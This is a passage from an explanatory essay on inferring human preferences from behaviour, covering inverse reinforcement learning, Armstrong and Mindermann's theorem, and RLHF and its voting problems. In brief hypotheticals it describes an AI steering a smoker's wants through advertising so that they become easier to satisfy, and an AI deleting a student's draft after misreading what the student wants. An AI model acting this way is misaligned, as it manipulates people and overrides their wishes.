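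On held-out episodes, the method predicted 64.7% of pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for standard adversarial IRL. When the researchers kept the mixture fixed within each episode, accuracy fell to 61.7% for pedestrians and 67.5% for drivers, so some of the improvement came from letting foresight vary with the situation. However, a program that copied people's actions without inferring any reward was more accurate than either version, at 68.9% for pedestrians and 79.4% for drivers.

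The reward function contains information that copying participants' behaviour would miss. It gave stepping forward a higher reward than waiting in all ten combinations of road position and distance from the nearest car that the researchers examined, even though participants waited more often than they stepped forward in six of them. This makes sense if participants wanted to cross the whole time but could foresee what would happen if they went too soon.

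The researchers also compared each person's estimated foresight with their questionnaire answers. Foresight varied less in more anxious pedestrians, but the relationship was weak and no longer statistically significant after allowing for how well they did on the task. On the motorway, the foresight of more impulsive people changed more when a car was close ahead. But that measure differed a lot from one training run to another, so it is too unreliable to describe an individual.

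A pedestrian who steps out in front of a car may not have looked ahead, or may have looked ahead and accepted the risk. Kim and colleagues assume that the reward function stays the same while foresight varies, so their method would attribute the difference between two such pedestrians to foresight.

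## Can behaviour alone separate what people want from their mistakes?

A pedestrian might take a risky step because of poor foresight or a taste for risk, and Kim and colleagues could only assume which. The same problem arises with the smoker who wants to quit. She buys cigarettes most days, perhaps because she values smoking, or perhaps because she keeps making the same mistake. We might hope to find out which by collecting enough data.

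Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it would not. They describe a person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The reward function contains everything the person wants. The planner contains everything that turns wants into actions, including false beliefs, forgetfulness and bias. Together they produce a policy, π, which says what the person does in every situation:

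p(R) = π.

A planner and a reward function are compatible with someone if together they produce that person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so watching the person would teach the observer nothing more. In the last section, watching someone in a second environment could reveal more about their rewards only because the observer already knew how they planned.

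The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p produces π when given R. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns π, so p(R) = π whatever R is. Everything the smoker does is therefore compatible with wanting to be healthy, wanting to be ill, or wanting to collect stamps.

### Three perfect explanations of a smoker

Armstrong and Mindermann give three explanations that fit any behaviour perfectly. Applied to the smoker, they look like this:

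| Planner | Reward function | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is exactly what she wants |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is the worst thing she could do |
| Indifferent: returns her actual behaviour, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |

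All three explanations predict every purchase she makes, but a helper would act very differently depending on which one they believed. A helper who believed the greedy explanation would keep her supplied with cigarettes. One who believed the anti-greedy explanation would take away both her cigarettes and her lunch. One who believed the indifferent explanation would have no reason to do anything.

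Most people would instead say that she values her health more than smoking, but that her planner gives too much weight to the next five minutes. This sensible explanation has an opposite that fits her behaviour equally well. If we reverse the sign of every reward and replace the planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives, the two reversals cancel and her behaviour stays the same. Under this second explanation, she wants lung disease, but her planning is so poor that she consistently plans to avoid it.

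A helper who can't narrow down the reward function can't choose a safe action either. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that see a distorted version of their reward. In its example, a robot observes a high reward whenever it stands in the shower. The shower may be corrupting the signal, but if the robot bakes cakes instead, the reward it observes for cakes may be the corrupt one.

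Regret is the gap between the best result a helper could have achieved and the result it achieved. Everitt and colleagues proved that, whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. This is because every reward function has a reversed version in which the best outcome becomes the worst. Suppose a helper can either supply cigarettes or hide them. One of these is worth 1 to the smoker and the other −1, but the helper doesn't know which. If it always supplies them, its regret is either 0 or 2. If it tosses a coin, its average result is 0, so its regret is 1 either way, and no strategy can guarantee less than that.

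This is a worst case, and most of us would say that a smoker who secretly wants lung disease is too unlikely to worry about. But we still need to explain what justifies that judgement.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one, a principle called Occam's razor. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the theorem, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. We reject this theory because the angels add nothing, but accepting it would make little practical difference because the predictions are the same. Two explanations of a person can also make the same predictions, but an AI would treat the person very differently depending on which one it acted on. One reader of the post suggests that an AI might class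 someone's coffee drinking as a mistake. It might equally class their *not* taking heroin as a mistake, since anyone who tried heroin would then behave as if they wanted it.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Imagine that the shortest program for the smoker's policy has a million lines. Their argument then has three steps:

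1. No compatible planner and reward function can be much shorter than a million lines in total, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy.
2. The greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent explanations are barely longer than that. Once we have the policy, we need only a few more lines to say "ignore the reward and do this", or "give 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else".
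3. The sensible explanation is probably longer. It also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad each one is, and the policy doesn't contain that information.

The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgements about rationality depend on who is judging. In a 1984 study, for example, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices in Allais's problem were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If what counts as a sensible explanation of the smoker's behaviour depends on the judge, a full statement of that explanation has to include information about the judge as well as the smoker.

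The conference NIPS (2018) published its reviewers' comments on the paper. One reviewer thought the authors had not justified this step, but their reply persuaded the reviewer to raise the paper's score. The same reviewer thought the regret result added little to the one by Everitt and colleagues, and that the argument about simplicity was the real contribution. Another reviewer objected that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any human data.

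The mirror image is a problem even if the conjecture is false. If the sensible explanation takes 1,050,000 lines, its mirror image takes only a line or two more, to add two minus signs. So even if the sensible explanation were the simplest of all, an explanation with exactly the opposite values would be almost as simple.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their result survives if we count a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations in the table, but it would leave others that split the information more evenly, as well as the mirror image.

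Their main caveat is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single symbol 0 and every rival takes millions of lines, and their claim would be false in that language. They therefore limit the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list take little code. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, which leaves a gap in the argument. Exploiting that gap isn't a promising way to separate what people want from their mistakes, though, because we would need to know which explanation was sensible before we could design the special language.

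Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which parts of behaviour express values and which are mistakes. They see this as an instance of David Hume's point that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is" alone. They still see some hope, because people constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, which means people must already share some normative assumptions. Even a weak assumption, such as that the smoker is not systematically trying to ruin her own life, lets us dismiss both the anti-greedy explanation and the mirror image.

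### When the model of human error is wrong

The usual normative assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is noisy rationality, which treats a person's most frequent choices as their best ones. This assumption is false because many human errors are systematic. Any replacement will also be at least slightly wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to actions would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. They therefore study how wrong a model can be before it leads to misleading conclusions.

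Some models of how people choose tolerate more error than others. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that if we assume people always choose perfectly, we have no margin for error. If we assume noisy rationality, we can still find the best policy as long as the person chooses the best action in each situation more often than any other. But we can be sure of ranking every policy correctly only if our sole mistake is about the amount of noise. If not buying cigarettes is the better choice for the smoker, she doesn't meet even the weaker condition, because she buys them most days.

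Errors about discounting can be especially damaging. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function may have almost nothing in common with the true one. The cause is the shaping described in the last section, in which a bonus for entering the park cancelled a penalty for leaving it. The two cancel only at the right discount factor. Suppose the potential of the park is 1,000, and we assume a discount factor of 0.90 when the true one is 0.91. Then 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units of reward are left over for every hour that ends in the park, which could outweigh everything else the woman cares about.

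The same thing can happen if we are slightly wrong about what her actions lead to. These are also worst cases, which depend on reward functions with very large parts that almost cancel out. We could rule out such functions in advance, but only by assuming something about what people want.

People may not discount by a constant factor. A common alternative is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t days away keeps 1/(1 + t) of its value. Someone who discounts this way values $100 in 30 days at about $3.23 now (100/31) and $110 in 31 days at about $3.44 (110/32), so they prefer the $110. Thirty days later their preference reverses, because the $100 is available immediately and $110 tomorrow is worth only $55.

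Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that is 30. At the front desk, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

which is better than going home for 0. But once the customer has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

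Customers with the same reward function behave differently depending on their planner. A resolute customer sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive one buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated one foresees this and never buys the membership.

Skalse and Abate prove that this causes trouble even for an observer who has unlimited data and knows exactly how the customer discounts and plans. The observer will almost never be able to work out what the customer would do if they discounted consistently. Two different reward functions show why:

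| | Keen but weak-willed | Likes buying memberships |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefit afterwards | 30 | 0 |

If both customers are naive hyperbolic discounters, then at the front desk each values buying a membership at 1 more than going home, and afterwards each values exercising at 1 less than going home. With the same amount of noise in their choices, they would behave identically. But if we ignore the delays, buying a membership and exercising is worth 13 to the keen customer, who would benefit from a push to exercise. It is worth 0 to the other customer, who gets 1 from buying a membership and going home.

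### Building in particular biases

One reply is to describe human errors more accurately. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) wrote a program that calculates the probability of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, noise and hyperbolic discounting, given what a person did. In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. The program infers either that her choices are very noisy, or that she somewhat prefers the café and failed to foresee the temptation.

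In another test, a character ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking a long way round to avoid the doughnuts. The program put the probability that the character preferred the café at 59%. A version that didn't allow for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. When the researchers showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% said the character preferred the café.

So the program can reach a conclusion we would miss by just counting choices. But the experiment can't show that the conclusion is right, because the character had no real tastes to check it against. The agreement shows at most that the program's assumptions were similar to the participants', and the participants were almost evenly split.

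The approach also depends on choosing the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. If we attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting instead, we might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An AI that drew this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

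A known bias can even help us infer what someone wants. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so we can't tell which one they prefer, but an over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues also found in experiments that a wrong model of bias can lead to large errors about rewards, but that the errors shrink as the model improves, which is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems.

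Narrowing the question also helps. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty, such as whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. It proves that we can sometimes recover exactly how a person trades off the two possible mistakes (here, treating a healthy patient and failing to treat a sick one), even if the person decides imperfectly. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because the set-up already specifies what counts as a mistake.

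### Learning the biases from known goals

We could learn people's biases by watching them pursue goals we already know, instead of listing the biases ourselves. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated people who moved around a grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. The researchers trained a neural network to model how these people planned, using their behaviour on 7,000 grids with known rewards, and then used it to infer the rewards on 1,000 others. They scored each method by acting on the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the available true reward this earned.

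| Method | Average share of the true reward |
|---|---|
| Learn the biases from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start from perfect planning, then learn biases and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Learn biases and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row shows that Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also arises in an experiment. Learning from scratch earned almost nothing, yet it predicted behaviour best. On new grids, it correctly predicted 72% of the moves of unbiased simulated people, compared with 64% for the same method when it started from perfect planning. Starting from perfect planning worked as a normative assumption that people are roughly competent, and without it the method inferred nearly worthless rewards.

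Shah and colleagues were cautious about their successes. The neural network was a poor planner. For unbiased people, the researchers recovered 87% of the reward using the network that had learned from known rewards, and 98% using an exact planner. They also had to assume that people make the same kinds of mistake from one task to the next, which they call a strong assumption because people may well use different shortcuts in different areas of life.

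*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the planner. It trains a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that the network learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour. The behaviour can be a clumsy attempt at the task, or something else that shows what a person wants, such as a gesture. The paper proves that with enough data this method gives the best possible guess about the reward. In tests, the method came close to the maximum score on the grid problems from Shah and colleagues and worked on simulated robot tasks.

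The guarantee holds only if later behaviour is of the same kind as in the training examples, and someone has to supply the known rewards. In a grid or a game of chess, researchers can set the goal and pay people to reach it, although participants may also have other goals, such as finishing early. But researchers can't set how a smoker feels about smoking. A dataset of smokers would need someone to label what each smoker really wanted, so the labels would contain the normative assumption.

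### Asking the smoker

Hearing the smoker say that she wants to quit doesn't settle what she wants, because speech is behaviour too, and her policy already includes everything she would say. On the greedy explanation, she gets a reward of 1 for buying cigarettes and another 1 for saying that she wishes she hadn't. On the indifferent explanation, she would say this whatever she wanted.

Her words become evidence once we assume that people usually mean what they say and know what they are talking about. This normative assumption is mild, most people would accept it, and it rules out all three explanations in the table. But it's sometimes false. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly unaware of their own biases. The participants in the choice blindness experiments sincerely explained choices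 they had never made. So we need a further assumption about which statements to trust.

Regret looks more useful than a general statement of values because it identifies a particular action as a mistake. It works well for the smoker, but Huckleberry Finn felt guilty after he protected Jim, and an AI that treated his regret as a sign of error would have corrected a good decision. People also regret sensible bets that lose.

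An AI could also influence the evidence. Suppose its advertising persuades the smoker to switch to an expensive brand, and she now says that she loves it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that her behaviour before and after is compatible both with her new choices expressing what she wants and with the AI having overridden what she wants. The difference matters because an AI that is unsure about her values may have a higher expected score if it steers her towards wants that are easy to satisfy. We could forbid this only after deciding which kinds of influence count as overriding what someone wants.

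### Looking inside the brain

The theorem is about what people do, and two people can do the same thing for different reasons. We might be able to tell those reasons apart if we could observe them in the brain.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. She decides to stay in. She may want the money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his manner that he will. If Alice were a computer program, we could tell which by reading her code. A program that wanted the money would estimate its chance of winning from the cards and stay in if that chance was above half, while one that wanted Bob to win would estimate it from his behaviour and stay in if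 it was below half.

The code contains information that her decision doesn't, but we can use it only because the programmer gave the variables names, such as "probability of winning", and we trust that the names are accurate. Neurons have no names, so researchers have to work out what a neuron represents from how its activity relates to the world and to behaviour. They still disagree about whether the orbitofrontal cortex represents value at all.

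Suppose researchers found a signal in the smoker's brain that rises at the sight of cigarettes, and showed that the rest of her brain selects whichever action will raise it most. Suppose also that she stopped buying cigarettes when they suppressed the signal. This would be strong evidence against the indifferent explanation as an account of how her brain works, because her behaviour would depend on something that ranks her options.

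We would naturally call the signal "reward", but someone else could call it "harm" and say that her brain perversely seeks harm out. No experiment could show which description is right, because both refer to the same cells doing the same things. We prefer "reward" because we assume that people mostly pursue what they want, which is a very reasonable assumption but not one we got from the recordings.

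In practice, researchers are more likely to disagree about what belongs to the reward function and what belongs to the planner. For example, they might disagree about whether the smoker's craving is part of what she wants or distorts her pursuit of it. Brain data could show that she craves cigarettes without enjoying them, but that would be evidence of a distortion only if we also assumed that enjoyment matters more than desire.

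Brain data could still help a great deal by narrowing the candidates from every imaginable reward function to a few signals that drive her behaviour. The remaining assumption would then be short enough to write down and argue about. But two neuroscientists with the same complete map of her brain could agree about everything she will ever do and still disagree about whether she wants to smoke.

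## What do AI systems learn from human comparisons?

Companies that build language models ask people which of two answers is better. This does not require a complete map of anyone's brain, which nobody has.

Suppose a smoker asks a chatbot how to get through a ten-hour flight without a cigarette. Answer A suggests nicotine gum and a good film. Answer B gives the same advice and adds a paragraph on where to get help with quitting. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices between such answers to train the chatbot:

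1. A language model that has already learned from a large amount of text writes two or more answers to each of many questions.
2. People read the answers and pick the better one.
3. Engineers fit a reward model, a neural network that reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score. They adjust the network until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible.
4. They train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before. The reward model has learned only from answers like those people compared, so its scores for very different answers are unreliable.

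The third step needs a formula that connects scores to choices. Engineers nearly always use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))],

where r is the score. If A scores one unit more than B, people should choose it 73% of the time. This is noisy rationality again, the assumption behind most inverse reinforcement learning, applied to a choice between two answers.

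The Bradley–Terry formula rests on strong assumptions about how people choose. Only the gap between the two scores matters, so if A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, A has to beat C by four to one. Preferences can't be circular, and the other available options make no difference. RLHF also fits one set of scores to everybody's choices. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical user" who stands in for all the real ones.

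### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. The fourth step of RLHF has a known mathematical solution, in which the trained model's probability of giving an answer depends on the answer's score. Rafailov and colleagues turned this around to get the score from the probabilities:

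r(answer) = c × ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant.

Here c is the strength of the penalty, and the constant is the same for all answers to one question, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Suppose c is 1, and training doubles the probability of answer A and halves that of B. The gap in scores is then ln(2) − ln(½), or about 1.39, which by the Bradley–Terry formula gives A an 80% chance of being chosen. Engineers adjust the language model directly until such predictions fit the recorded choices. DPO is simpler to run, but it still uses the comparisons, the formula and a single set of scores.

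Developers can also replace some of the human raters with AI models. In Constitutional AI, which the company Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles. A language model uses them to criticise and rewrite its own answers, then learns from the rewritten versions. A model also compares pairs of answers according to the principles. Anthropic trained a reward model on these AI comparisons, which covered harmlessness, and on human comparisons of helpfulness. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider move towards AI raters, often because researchers consider people too slow, expensive or unreliable.

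Whoever writes the principles could settle our example without a vote, by writing one that requires the chatbot to mention help with quitting whenever someone asks about smoking.

### Votes and averages

Suppose the decision does depend on a vote, and 60% of raters prefer answer A. They don't want to quit, and B's extra paragraph annoys them slightly, so A is worth 1 unit more to them. The other 40% want to quit, and B is worth 10 units more to them. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units. But if all raters vote for the answer they prefer, A gets 60% of the votes, and the reward model scores it ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, higher than B. The chatbot learns to leave the paragraph out. It would learn the same thing if B were worth 1,000 units more to the minority.

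Raters who make mistakes would produce a better result. If each person's own choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, those who prefer A by 1 unit choose it only 73% of the time, while those who prefer B by 10 almost always choose B. A's share of the votes falls to 44%, and B scores about 0.25 higher than A. But this depends on how strong the preferences are. If the majority preferred A by 3 units, A would get 57% of the votes, even though B would still be better by 2.2 units on average.

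(These averages assume that a unit means the same for every rater. As with the two travellers who both ranked Cardiff first, nothing in people's choices guarantees this.)

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Whether a rater wants to quit smoking is one example. The paper's own example is a chatbot that advises students on getting into college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less, which slightly improves its answers for most students but badly hurts those who need the money.

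Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each answer beats the others. Suppose we add answer C, which gives only a helpline number. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
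| A wins | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B wins | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C wins | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Everyone prefers B to C, yet adding C to the comparisons moves B ahead of A. Raters who favor A could also exploit the rule by pretending to prefer C to B. B's average would then fall to 40% and A would win.

Collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people always vote for the answer they prefer, no method can reliably work out from anonymous comparisons which answer is better on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO follows Borda count too.

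But comparisons do rank answers by their average worth when people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer, as they might if raters differed only in small, random matters of taste. Answers about Pell Grants don't meet this condition, because the information matters enormously to a few students and hardly at all to the rest.

Hidden context can also come from the instructions that raters receive. Anthropic has published a dataset in which people judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on it and tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer for 52% of the jailbreaks. The model trained only on harmlessness did so for 4%, but it did no better than chance at picking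 the more helpful answer to ordinary questions. A model trained on both kinds of judgement, without labels to tell them apart, preferred the harmful answer for 25% of the jailbreaks.

The researchers then fitted a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. Answers that were helpful but harmful tended to get a wide range, because the two groups of judgements conflicted. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the rate of harmful choices fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. So the comparisons contained signs of the conflict that a single score per answer had hidden.

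Gölz and colleagues calculate how much users could lose in the worst case. They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that users make mistakes at a rate set by β. When β is 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time. At that value, if each user makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average worth for some populations. RLHF can do much worse, especially when the penalty in the fourth step limits which answers the model can give. An alternative that doesn't use scores, called Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee. The method searches for a way of answering that wins at least half its comparisons against any allowed rival. We don't know how close real users come to these worst cases.

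### Testing the model of choice

Even a single rater may not choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Researchers usually assume that people comparing clips of a robot or a car prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it includes no damage, but most of us would prefer the second.

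Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. To test this, they taught people to steer a delivery van around a grid where every coin, roadblock and collision was worth a stated sum of money, so the researchers knew the true rewards. Fifty people then made 1,812 choices between short journeys. For choices not used in fitting, the regret model gave a typical probability of about 57% to the option people chose, compared with 54% for a model based on total reward and 50% for guessing. The regret model predicted choices only modestly better, but it made more difference to learning. It learned to drive the van well from fewer comparisons, although both models did well with enough data.

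The two models also differ on risk. Suppose the van can stay put for 0 or take a turning with equal chances of a loss of 10 and a win. The turning is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who compares only outcomes, and never makes a mistake, ranks them the same way in both cases, with the win first, staying put second and the loss last. From their choices we can learn only an ordinal utility function, which gives the order of the outcomes but not enough information to decide whether to take the gamble. Someone who judges by regret compares the decisions themselves, so they prefer the turning only if the win is more than 10.

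The difference between competing preference models matters less for chatbots at present, because RLHF usually treats a whole answer as one step. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the models are largely the same in that case. They expect the difference to matter more for language models that make long series of decisions.

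The researchers' approach is to change how people choose instead of changing the formula. In the van task, people followed a chosen model more closely when the researchers showed them the relevant totals or trained them to use it. Rewording the question also helped in some cases. However, training for one of the models failed when people had to apply it to a new task, perhaps because they were tired. The van task had known rewards, so the researchers could check that they were changing only how people expressed a preference. Nobody could make that check for raters judging advice to a smoker. If a new question changes the raters' answers, it may have helped them express what they care about or given them a different standard to apply. The psychologists who argue that people construct preferences on the spot would expect it to have given them a different standard.

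In prospect theory, people judge gains and losses from a reference point. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues drew on this idea in 2024 to propose Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which needs only a good or bad label for each answer, not comparisons between pairs. The method measures each answer against a reference point, and further improvements count for less as the answer moves away from that point. In their tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat methods that use comparisons. This shows that the method is useful for training, but it's weak evidence that raters judge chatbot answers as prospect theory describes. Gölz and colleagues point out that, like DPO, it ignores disagreement between users.

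### Measuring how much people care

Many of these problems would shrink if raters could show how strongly they prefer an answer, and the simplest way to find out is to ask them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people rated one answer as "much better" or "slightly better" than another, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If we ignore ties, we would expect the same rate from people who each have a stable preference and act on it 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The "slightly better" judgements were less consistent, so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

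Another approach is to measure how long people take to choose. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard theory in psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one by a fixed amount. Evidence builds up faster when the options differ more in worth, so people choose faster when their preference is stronger. If we ignore the response times, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula.

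With the boundary set at 1, the average choice and the average time reveal the gap between the options:

gap in worth = (share choosing A − share choosing B) / average time.

Suppose the gap is 3 for one pair of answers and 4 for another. People choose the better answer 99.8% of the time for the first pair and almost 100% for the second, so we would need thousands of choices to tell the two gaps apart. But the average time people take to choose falls by a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.25.

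Response times could also help with our 60–40 split. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that choices and response times together reveal a group's average preference, even if each member is anonymous and makes only one choice. The smokers who want to quit would pick B quickly and everyone else would pick A slowly, so B would get the higher average. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly concludes that choices alone are not always enough for a reward model to adapt to a new person, but that adding response times can make them sufficient.

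The proof by Echenique and colleagues assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before choosing. A cautious person who waits for more evidence takes longer, and so would look like someone who cares less. This is the old problem of comparing utilities between people, which the proof avoids by assuming a shared boundary. Echenique and colleagues tested their method on simulations and on real choices between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later, which are much quicker to read than two pages of advice.

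Response times have so far been disappointing on real comparisons of chatbot answers. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that ranks comparisons by strength of preference. The method worked well with response times in simulations, but they did not help on a real dataset from 227 raters, with four judgements of each pair of answers. This may be because raters also had to explain their choices and fill in other ratings. Using raters' own statements of how strong their preferences were raised the score on a standard test of reward models by only 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Using agreement among the four raters of each pair raised it by 3 points.

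Agreement among raters is a risky substitute for how strongly they feel, though. In our example, raters split 60–40 between A and B, so a method that relies on agreement would treat the preference as weak, even though the answer matters a great deal to four raters in ten.

### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Better measurement would still only give us preferences, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences represent values poorly. A preference leaves out the reasons behind it. One rater might choose answer A because she values brevity, and another because he thinks a chatbot shouldn't tell adults how to live. The reward model receives the same vote from both. But if the next question is about drinking, and the shorter answer mentions getting help, the two raters will probably disagree. De Font-Reaulx objects to utility functions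 because they also leave out these reasons.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first judges each option by separate values, such as honesty and kindness, then weighs those judgements against each other where they can, and finally chooses. In this account, as in Walasek and Brown's, some pairs of options have no ranking, but a single score hides this.

Another of their objections is that raters usually judge how good something is of its kind, such as how well an answer follows instructions, rather than whether it is good for the user's life as a whole. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) notes that "preference" data often come from people applying someone else's rubric instead of giving their own opinions. It describes a dataset from 3,603 people in five countries who did follow their own opinions.

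Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score from a reward model is reasonable for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against comfort. For a general assistant that helps someone over many years, they would instead aim for standards for a good assistant, agreed on by the people it affects. Such standards could require the assistant to mention help with quitting even if most raters find it tiresome. But people would have to agree on the standards, and developers would still need a way to check whether an answer meets them, such as the obvious one of asking people to compare answers.

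### What researchers mean by values

Smart and colleagues studied what AI researchers mean by "values". They started from four influential papers on training language models and other AI systems with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept 94 that dealt with value alignment. They report that 79% of these did not define or describe values, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, 90% treated values as measurable, and 91% did not specify whose values they meant.

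How far can we trust these percentages? Two of the researchers read each paper, and the survey gives their overall agreement as about 85%. But the 15 figures it lists for separate questions average only 70%. (The researchers discussed and resolved some disagreements, which may explain part of the difference.) Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, gives a clearer picture:

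| Question about each paper | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does it treat values as measurable? | 89% | 0.54 |
| Does it treat values as preferences or principles? | 86% | 0.47 |
| Does it define values? | 75% | 0.22 |
| Does it recognise one basic value or several? | 54% | 0.22 |
| Does it treat values as fixed or changing? | 51% | 0.13 |

The findings about measurement and preferences are fairly solid. The 79% figure is less solid because the readers often disagreed about what counts as a definition. We can learn very little from the survey's finding that 53% of papers treat values as fixed. The researchers also started from four papers that all involve learning from human preferences, and it isn't surprising that most of the papers citing them use preferences too. So the survey is better evidence about research on human feedback than about AI alignment as a whole.

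### Do engineers need a theory of value?

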